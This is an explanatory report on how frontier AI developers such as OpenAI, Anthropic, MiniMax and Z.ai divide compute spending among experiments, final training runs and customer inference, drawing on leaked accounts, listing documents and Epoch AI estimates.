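# How frontier AI developers divide computing power among experiments, training and customer service

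## What AI developers use computing power for, and how it is counted

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use large numbers of specialised chips, mainly Nvidia's graphics processors and processors designed by Google and Amazon. The computing power of these chips is usually called "compute". Developers use broadly the same kinds of chips to test research ideas, train the models they release and run those models for users. The supply at any moment is limited, so using more compute for one purpose usually leaves less for the others.

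Outsiders see little of how a developer divides its compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to track three things: the allocation of compute, the amount of AI research that AI itself performs, and the oversight of AI agents. The allocation raises two questions. The first is how much compute now goes to experiments, to training released models and to customers. The second is how those shares would change if AI systems did much of the research. Those systems would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, while paying customers competed for the same supply.

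Research's share of a developer's compute can fall even as the amount it receives rises. If a developer's fleet quadruples in a year while the share for research falls from 60 to 40 percent, research has about 2.7 times as much compute as before. Growth this fast does occur. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

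### From the first experiment to the customer

Work on a new model begins with small experiments. A researcher changes one thing, such as the mixture of training data, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3. It estimates how many arithmetic operations each innovation took to develop and how fast the hardware was. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, computing requirements doubled each year, so these experiments are small only compared with the later stages of work on a model.

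An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. To reduce this uncertainty before an expensive training run, developers run scaling tests, in which they train a series of models of increasing size, plot how performance changes and extrapolate to the size they have in mind. Ted Moskovitz, who runs Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes the team's job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models".

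Developers also have existing models write training material for new ones, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. This material is called synthetic data. They also train some models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, lists all of this as spending before the final training run.

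The final training run directly produces the model that the public gets. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. Post-training follows, and Epoch AI explains that it can improve a model's reasoning or prevent it from answering malicious requests. Training for reasoning typically combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Research compute covers everything up to and including the final run. At the three companies that Denain and Wu compared, final runs accounted for less than half of the spending on research compute.

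Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Customer inference is the part that serves users, whether or not they pay. It begins when the developer releases the model and, unlike a training run, continues for as long as people use the product, growing with their use.

Developers also run models for their own work, which is called internal inference. For example, their programmers use coding agents, systems in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* for October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. An agent that did the work of a human AI researcher with little supervision would be an automated researcher. Running it would also be internal inference, and would count as research compute but not as experiment compute. Experiment compute is what remains of research compute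 after subtracting final training runs and the running of automated researchers. The distinction hardly matters for a laboratory staffed by people, because it has no automated researchers to run.

### Where training and inference overlap

AI developers use inference, which means running a model to produce output, for research as well as for serving customers. Discussions of AI spending often overlook this and equate training with research and inference with customer service. During reinforcement learning, a model may produce many long attempts at each problem before the training process adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Producing those attempts is inference, and generating synthetic data is entirely inference. Both count as research because their purpose is to build a better model and no customer receives the output.

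A developer could use a growing share of its chip time for inference without serving more customers, by lengthening the reinforcement learning stage or generating more data. The percentage of compute a company uses "on inference" is therefore hard to interpret unless whoever reports it also says what the inference is for.

The overlap also affects efficiency. A model generates text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must fetch weights from memory, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Pretraining processes long stretches of text at once and keeps the chip busier. A workload's utilization is the fraction of the chip's rated speed that it achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For reinforcement learning, which they call inference-heavy, they give 5 to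 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Going by the middle of each range, the same amount of reinforcement learning would be about three times as expensive under the appendix's figures.

### Money, chip-hours, capacity and operations

Money is the most common measure of computing power because most disclosures and leaks are in dollars. The amount of computing a dollar buys varies, and Denain and Wu allowed for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 for an hour on one chip. Dollar figures may also be incomplete. For example, Z.ai's published figure for research compute includes the fees it paid to outside suppliers but not the hardware it owns.

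A count of chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) leaves out price, but it treats all chips as equal even though some are much faster than others. Nvidia's GB200 has 2.53 times the rated speed of the older H100, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity to perform 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, the H100's rated speed with numbers stored in 8 binary digits. The unit measures the capacity in service on a given date, whereas spending and chip-hours are totals over a period. Companies more often disclose the electrical power of their data centers, in gigawatts, and converting that to H100-equivalents depends on which chips they use. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts,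 so a megawatt supports about 690 H100s. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is faster, so a megawatt of GB200s provides roughly 1,210 H100-equivalents.

OpenAI disclosed a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is about what the disclosed figure covers. It probably covers only computing equipment, but it might include cooling and the rest of the building, which would mean fewer chips. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Estimates of this kind measure the size of a developer's fleet but not how it is divided, because research and customer inference draw on the same total.

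Rated speed is also an imperfect guide to how much work a fleet can do for users. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents would miss much of the increase in agent capacity.

Comparisons between companies can change considerably depending on the measure used. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Yet OpenAI estimated in a memo for investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of that year, about three quarters of OpenAI's own power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or less power-efficient, or that the two figures may rest on different accounting. The memo's figure for Anthropic is also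 a competitor's estimate.

The remaining measure is the number of arithmetic operations that the chips actually perform. Researchers usually describe the size of a training run this way. Denain and Wu connect operations to money with a formula:

cost = operations ÷ (rated speed per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing the number of operations a job needs by the number a chip actually performs per hour gives the chip-hours required, and multiplying those by the price per chip-hour gives the cost in dollars. Lower utilization means more chip-hours for the same operations, or fewer operations for the same money.

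In an invented example, a developer spends $30 million on experiments and $30 million on a training run in the same year. The training run uses new chips equal to an H100, at $2 an hour each. The experiments use older chips that are half as fast, at $1 an hour each. At 16-bit precision, which training usually uses, an H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second. The training run gets 15 million chip-hours, or 54 billion chip-seconds, and at 30 percent utilization it performs about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The experiments get 30 million chip-hours, or 108 billion chip-seconds, and at 10 percent utilization they perform 5.4 × 10^24 operations, about a third as many.

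| Measure | Experiments | Training run | Training run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $30 million | $30 million | 50% |
| Chip-hours | 30 million | 15 million | 33% |
| H100-equivalents in service, average over the year | about 1,700 | about 1,700 | 50% |
| Operations | 5.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 75% |

The share in chip-hours is low because of the older chips. The increase from 50 to 75 percent is due to utilization alone. Denain and Wu expect real experiments to have lower utilization than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail and need debugging, but they give no figure for the difference. A long reinforcement learning stage would narrow the gap by lowering the final run's utilization.

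### Where compute appears in company accounts

Accountants sort costs by their role in the business, and compute falls under three lines. One is cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering a product. For an AI developer that is mainly inference, so *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) subtracts inference costs from revenue to estimate OpenAI's gross margin. The paper notes that the share of revenue OpenAI owed to Microsoft would normally belong in this line too, although it is not a compute cost. OpenAI's cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, and TechSpot names inference as the likely cause.

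Research and development expenses include both compute for research and researchers' pay, some of it in company stock. At OpenAI, these expenses were $19.18 billion in 2025. Counting all of that as compute would overstate the share of the company's computing power used for research.

Sevilla and colleagues infer that OpenAI counts the cost of serving free ChatGPT users as sales and marketing spending. The free version attracts customers much as advertising does. They based the inference on conflicting news reports. The Information put OpenAI's sales and marketing spending for 2024 at $300 million, then reported $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and called this nearly double the whole of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of just over $1 billion. The audited accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* are consistent with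 the inference, showing $1.11 billion for 2024. The $300 million figure presumably left out a large expense, and the cost of serving free users is a good candidate.

OpenAI's sales and marketing expense had reached $5.73 billion by 2025, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. That is enough to include the roughly $4 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimate OpenAI spent on free users that year. However, the newsletter capefearadvisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, reports that only $527 million of OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft, one of its main compute suppliers, fell under sales and marketing, compared with $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. If sales and marketing expense does include inference for free users, other suppliers must have provided most of it.

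The same line means something different at Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services and keep part of the revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books the full sale as revenue and the partners' part as sales and marketing. Anthropic also pays for the chips. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only a 20 percent share of such sales through Microsoft and did not pay for the compute. The chips used to provide much the same service could therefore appear in Anthropic's costs but not in OpenAI's. Epoch AI reckons that the treatment of these arrangements could shift its estimates of the two companies' compute by 10 to 25 percent. It adds that a developer may be unable to move such chips to research, which is a reason to leave them out when measuring how the developer divides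 its own supply.

A company can avoid these difficulties by dividing the compute bill itself, as Anthropic did in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Most of the bill for the first half of the year went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The research and development total still combines experiments with final training runs, and separating them requires estimating what the final runs cost.

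## Experiments compared with final training runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The $5 billion comes from leaked financial figures, and the $500 million is a sum of separate estimates for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and other models. The remaining 90 percent is inferred by subtraction, and nobody outside the company observed the work that used it.

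### How Epoch AI arrived at $5 billion

OpenAI showed the financial figures to investors in September 2024, and The Information and The New York Times reported them. They included $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for amortized research compute. Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was one year's portion of a larger sum. Epoch AI assumed OpenAI was spreading the sum over two years, which would make it $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training. It combined the two categories because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research.

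The two-year schedule is a guess. If the spending was spread over four years, $1 billion a year would mean $4 billion in total. Research compute would then total $7 billion, and the final runs' share would be about 7 percent. The total based on two years could also be too high. If some of the $1 billion was a second instalment on research from 2023, OpenAI spent less than $2 billion on new research in 2024. If it spent only $1 billion, the total would be $4 billion and the final runs' share about 12 percent.

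The figures also predate the end of 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI considers the overall level plausible because OpenAI had revenue of around $3.7 billion that year and made a large loss, which means it spent much more than $4 billion. This supports the total bill, but not how the documents divide it.

### What the final runs cost

GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive model in the estimate. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of a chip-hour, because it had better evidence about the chips and dates than about the number of operations. That evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. For each input, Epoch AI chose a low and a high value, with a 10 percent chance that the true value is below the low one and a 10 percent chance that it is above the high one. The last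 column below gives the geometric mean of the two values.

| Input | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Length of the run in days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

Using the middle values:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours = 184 million chip-hours

184 million chip-hours × $2.12 = about $390 million

The cost is $130 million if all three inputs take their low values and $1.2 billion if all three take their high values, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently and each has a lognormal distribution, there is an 80 percent chance that the cost is between roughly $200 million and $750 million.

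For OpenAI's other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations used in training and converted it to dollars with standard assumptions about utilization and chip prices. Its range for GPT-4o was 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $19 million to $94 million at 30 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour. The range for Sora Turbo, a video model, was much wider, from 10^24 to 10^26. For the o-series reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1 to 30 percent of the compute used to train the models they started from, presumably GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

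These ranges are wide, but the final runs come to less than half of the money even when every input is set to give the highest cost. With 30 percent utilization and $3 an hour for all the models, they would have cost about $1.8 billion, or 37 percent of $5 billion.

The size of OpenAI's chip fleet provides a rough check that does not use the leaked spending figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the fleet at about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and nearly 390,000 a year later, based on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed. If the fleet grew steadily, it supplied about 1.9 billion H100-hours during 2024. GPT-4.5's training run, at 184 million H100-hours, would be about a tenth of that. Since some of the fleet was serving customers, the run's share of research compute would be somewhat higher than a tenth, but still well below half.

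### Two Chinese developers' listing documents

An estimate for one company in one year could reflect something peculiar to that company. MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, allow a comparison because their listing documents disclosed what they had spent on research compute. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs.

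A company pays for a model's development months before the release, so Denain and Wu compared spending in each period with the models released in a period starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

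They took each model's operation count from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little. To convert operations to money, they assumed that both companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same rated speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. They therefore assumed lower utilization than Epoch AI's database normally does. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing random values for utilization, price and any uncertain operation counts. In each repetition they applied the same price to all models, since a high market price would make every run more expensive, and they did the same with utilization. Errors in these two inputs therefore do not average out across models.

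| Developer | Research compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on the estimated cost of one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put that cost at $18 million, with a 90 percent interval from $5 million to $51 million. They defend the estimate by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 and that companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models. They describe Hailuo 02 as about 40 percent of MiniMax's training compute for the year, but $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. Although middle estimates of uncertain quantities need not add up exactly, the gap is another sign that this model's cost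 is very uncertain.

Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's research compute falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This figure is too low for the remaining models, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the experiments behind them. If Hailuo's share of research compute matched its share of revenue, the figure for the remaining models would be about 18 percent. With Hailuo included, final runs would be nearly half of MiniMax's research compute if Hailuo 02 really cost $51 million. The claim that final runs use a minority of research compute is therefore much safer for OpenAI and Z.ai than for MiniMax.

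The spending totals are also less certain than audited accounts might suggest. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost the same amount that Denain and Wu give for twelve months. For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's $216 million for the previous six months. One explanation is that Denain and Wu's totals do not cover the full periods they describe, in which case the true research totals are larger and the final runs' shares are smaller. Z.ai's total also omits the company's own hardware, which has the same effect.

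### Unreleased models and idle chips

The estimated 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute that did not go into released models includes small tests, scaling experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. If a developer trained a full-size model, found it disappointing and started again, the first run would count towards the 90 percent even though it used as many chips as a final run. So would the training of a model that was complete but not yet public when the period ended. The estimates therefore do not measure how much compute went into large training runs.

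Denain and Wu also left out any models that the companies sold directly to customers without releasing them publicly. They expect this omission to have a small effect because the largest models were probably public, or because the private ones were public models with a little additional training.

These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because Denain and Wu expect lower utilization in experiments. If chips used for other research achieved half the utilization of those used for final runs, at the same price and rated speed, each dollar of other research would buy half as many operations. Final runs would then account for about 18 percent of operations at OpenAI, compared with 9.6 percent of spending, and about 37 percent of operations at MiniMax, compared with 22.6 percent of spending.

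Final runs would account for half of OpenAI's computing operations only if utilization in its other research were less than one-ninth of that in the final runs, which is hard to believe. The gap would have to be about sevenfold at Z.ai but only 3.4-fold at MiniMax. A 3.4-fold gap is possible if much of MiniMax's other work was reinforcement learning or synthetic data generation, which keep chips less busy than pretraining does. The finding for OpenAI therefore holds for operations as well as spending, but the finding for MiniMax might not.

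### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A frontier developer has to run experiments to find out which of many plausible ideas will work in a large model. A developer some distance behind can learn much of this from publications and rumors. It can also train on text generated by a frontier model, study how that model behaves, or work with more confidence because it knows that something is possible. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore be able to skip many experiments and devote more of their research compute to final runs.

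If OpenAI spent $500 million on final training runs and $4.5 billion on everything else, a competitor that already knew what to do might produce similar models for a small fraction of the original cost.

MiniMax's share fits this prediction, and there is separate evidence that the company learned from a frontier developer. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. Z.ai fits less well, since its share is only slightly above OpenAI's. Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which could mean that it learned from Claude's output, but Denain and Wu put little weight on this because the web already contains a lot of AI-written text.

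Three companies are too few to separate the effect of following from other differences between them. The contrast between MiniMax and OpenAI mostly disappears without the Hailuo models, and the interval for the remaining models includes both OpenAI's and Z.ai's shares. A company's choice of products or its release policy could also explain a difference. A company that publishes nearly everything it trains will have a high final-run share even if it runs as many experiments as its rivals.

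Shares are also hard to use as a test of the idea. Z.ai spent about $190 million on research compute other than final runs, compared with OpenAI's $4.5 billion, and may have saved a great deal by following others. But its final runs were also much cheaper than OpenAI's, so the ratio between the two kinds of spending was nearly the same. A fair test would compare what a leader and a follower spent on experiments to reach the same level of capability, and the listing documents do not include those figures.

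### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

All three estimates cover 2024 and 2025, when developers were changing how they trained their models. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

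Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September of that year, they found ways to use far more reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it was much cheaper because post-training used so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that developers could use the new methods to match a model's previous performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, and still spends $2 million on post-training.

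OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and obtained a better model than GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks the necessary experiments prevented this. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of testing, and each test is slower and more expensive with a large model, because the model has to produce long attempts at many tasks. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality training tasks. Competitors were gaining on it and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, so the company chose a smaller model that it could improve quickly.

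Measurements published in December 2026 fit this account. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discusses models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, with lower values being better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137, so better pretraining had helped it less than reinforcement learning had helped o3.

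Epoch AI considers it likely that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was cheaper. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, based on a projection for 2025 reported by The Information. The 2024 figure assumes a two-year schedule, but a four-year schedule gives $7 billion, which is still less than $9 billion. The 2025 projection looks low, if anything, because OpenAI's later accounts show $10.59 billion in research and development payments to Microsoft alone.

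If OpenAI's final runs had cost $480 million again in 2025, they would have made up about 5 percent of $9 billion. Epoch AI has not published such an estimate, and OpenAI released other models that year. The example only shows that the final runs' share can fall by half even if their cost stays the same.

Epoch AI expected final runs to grow again. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further large increases in post-training would then make the whole run much larger. Mainly for this reason, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It said a shortage of good data or training tasks could delay the return to larger runs.

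### Claude models trained with under 10^26 operations

Anthropic provided more direct evidence on the size of final runs in December 2026. Faisal reports from Kaplan's article that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same and clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This clarification matters because the models owe so much to reinforcement learning.

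Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan's explanation is rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer get a better model from the same number of operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

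A training run at the ceiling of 10^26 operations would take about 94 million H100-hours and cost about $190 million, assuming 16-bit precision, 30 percent utilization and $2 an hour. It would cost about $560 million at 15 percent utilization and $3 an hour, the expensive ends of the ranges that Denain and Wu used for pretraining. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). More than half of the compute bill went to research and development, so research compute cost at least roughly $4.5 billion. A single run at the ceiling would account for 4 to 13 percent of that.

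Anthropic's training includes more than one run, however, so a low limit on the size of each run does not by itself prove that final runs were a small part of the total. Suppose the company trained ten models from scratch in the first nine months of 2026, each with 10^26 operations. You's figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter brings the nine-month bill to almost $19 billion. If half of that was for research, the ten runs would account for about 20 percent of research compute at the lower cost per run and about 60 percent at the higher one. The true share is probably well below these figures, because many of the models used considerably fewer operations and new versions often start from an existing pretrained model.

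"Most" also allows for a few much larger runs. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov said the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, called Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He considers 3 × 10^26 possible for the first version of Fable 5. This is a guess from indirect evidence, but a run of that size would use three times as much computing power as one at the ceiling, and a handful of such runs could use more than all the smaller ones combined.

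The statement also doesn't cover models that Anthropic has not released. Kaplan's charts include three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the one with the lowest loss is the most capable model in use inside the company. While these models remain unreleased, their training does not count as a final run, whatever its size. If Anthropic releases one of them in 2027, the chip-hours used to train it will count as part of a final run.

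A developer can also train a large model, have it write training material and then train a smaller model on that material. In discussing GPT-5, Epoch AI asked whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. The usual definition excludes it. A small final run may therefore depend on a great deal of compute elsewhere in the research budget, and a company that relied more on this method would report smaller runs without doing less training overall.

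The effect of better algorithms on the experiments' share of computing power depends on how the developer uses the computing power it saves. Better algorithms let a final run reach a given level of capability with less computing power, and developers need experiments to find them. Both effects would raise the experiments' share. But experiments also need less computing power, because a test model reaches a given performance with fewer operations.

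Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year. Most of its final runs stay under the ceiling, which is a fixed number of operations, so they cannot absorb an increase of that size unless they become much more numerous or much less efficient. If they have not, it is fairly safe to conclude that most of the additional compute is going to a few very large runs, to other research or to customers.

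## How much goes to research and how much to serving customers

Most developers whose figures are known have spent more on research compute than on customer inference. The exception is OpenAI in 2025, when it spent roughly the same on both. In the table below, research's share is research compute divided by the sum of the two.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Customer inference | Research's share | Source | Reliability |
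|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% | Leaked investor documents, adjusted by Epoch AI | Medium: close to the reported total |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8 billion | $8.4 billion | 49% | Press reports of compute spending | Low to medium: conflicts with leaked audited accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports of company projections | Medium: inference derived from a profit margin |
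| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Listing documents | High for the amounts, but may omit free users |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Listing documents | High for the amounts, but omits hardware the company owns |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 73% | Prospectus for the total, a reported margin for the division | High for the total, medium for the division |

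Research compute here includes final training runs.

### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's total compute bill is more consistent with the $5 billion estimate for research than with the $7 billion that a four-year accounting schedule would give. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024. Subtracting $2 billion for inference leaves $4.8 billion for research, close to the lower estimate. The four-year schedule would imply a total of $9 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the reported bill unless the two figures reflect different ways of spreading costs over time.

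OpenAI's audited accounts are consistent with more than $2 billion of inference spending that year. Cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, and sales and marketing expense was about $0.8 billion higher than an earlier press figure that presumably left out free users. If the cost of revenue and the extra $0.8 billion had all gone to inference, it would have cost about $3.5 billion, and research would have received about half of the $6.8 billion. This is an extreme case, because cost of revenue also included Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Research probably received about two thirds or a little more.

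### Checking OpenAI's 2025 division against its accounts

OpenAI's reported bill for cloud compute rose to $16.3 billion in 2025. Press reports put inference at $8.4 billion, which leaves $7.9 billion for research. Epoch AI puts research spending at about $8 billion, or half of the total, slightly less than the $9 billion it had earlier estimated from a projection. Research spending rose by about 60 percent from 2024, while its share of the compute bill fell from 71 to 49 percent.

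The leaked audited accounts appear to contradict this, since they list $19.18 billion of research and development expense and only $7.5 billion of cost of revenue. If the first were all research compute and the second all customer inference, research would account for 72 percent of the total. But research and development expense includes researchers' pay, and cost of revenue probably omits inference for free users.

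The reported inference cost of $8.4 billion is $0.9 billion more than the total cost of revenue, so if both figures are right, at least $0.9 billion of inference must be recorded on another expense line. The cost of serving free users can explain the difference. If serving them cost roughly $4 billion, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated, and all of it was recorded under sales and marketing, the expenses would divide as follows.

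| Line in OpenAI's 2025 accounts | Total | Inference | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Both | $13.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $4.8 billion |

The $3.1 billion left in cost of revenue would have to cover Microsoft's share of revenue, payment processing and customer support, which is plausible. The $1.7 billion left in sales and marketing would have to cover advertising and sales staff. That is several times the $300 million reported for 2024, so either OpenAI greatly expanded its marketing or free users cost more than $4 billion. The accounts are also consistent with a much lower cost for free users, as low as $0.9 billion.

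If OpenAI spent an estimated $8 billion on research compute, about $11.2 billion of its research and development expense would remain for researchers' pay, company stock, data and other costs. Staff costs could account for much of the remainder, but they cannot explain why OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of payments to Microsoft as research and development, $2.6 billion more than its estimated research compute. OpenAI also rents chips from other companies, so its research compute could be even higher.

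Some of the payments may have been for services other than chips, or for reserved chips that stood idle. Costs may also be recorded in the accounts in a different year from the reported cloud bill, or the reported bill of $16.3 billion may be incomplete. OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft under all three lines total $17.2 billion, which is more than that bill. Subtracting an assumed $2.5 billion for Microsoft's share of revenue leaves $14.7 billion, and so only $1.6 billion of the bill for all other suppliers. But if free users cost $4 billion, other suppliers must have provided about $3.5 billion of inference for them, because Microsoft received only $527 million under sales and marketing. Under these assumptions, the total bill would be at least $18.1 billion.

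The conflicting figures affect the split between research and inference less than they affect the total. If research compute was $10.6 billion and inference was $8.4 billion, research received 56 percent. If that research figure and the $16.3 billion total are both correct, inference was only $5.7 billion and research received 65 percent. Epoch AI's description of the 2025 split as roughly even is therefore reasonable, but a modest majority for research fits the accounts somewhat better. Either way, research's share was probably smaller than in 2024.

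### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on projections that The Information reported that December. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported $4.1 billion for training models, which Epoch AI treats as research compute.

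Nobody reported the cost of inference directly. Epoch AI calculated it from a gross margin of 40 percent, the part of revenue that remains after the direct cost of serving customers:

customer inference = $4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

This assumes that compute is the only cost of serving customers. If support staff or payment processing made up some of the $2.7 billion, inference cost less and research's share was higher. The remaining $2.9 billion of expenses covers pay and everything else. Epoch AI calls the estimates somewhat speculative because such reports do not show exactly how a company classified its costs.

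The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, which matches Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year. This is reassuring, but the two amounts and the reported total could come from the same internal documents.

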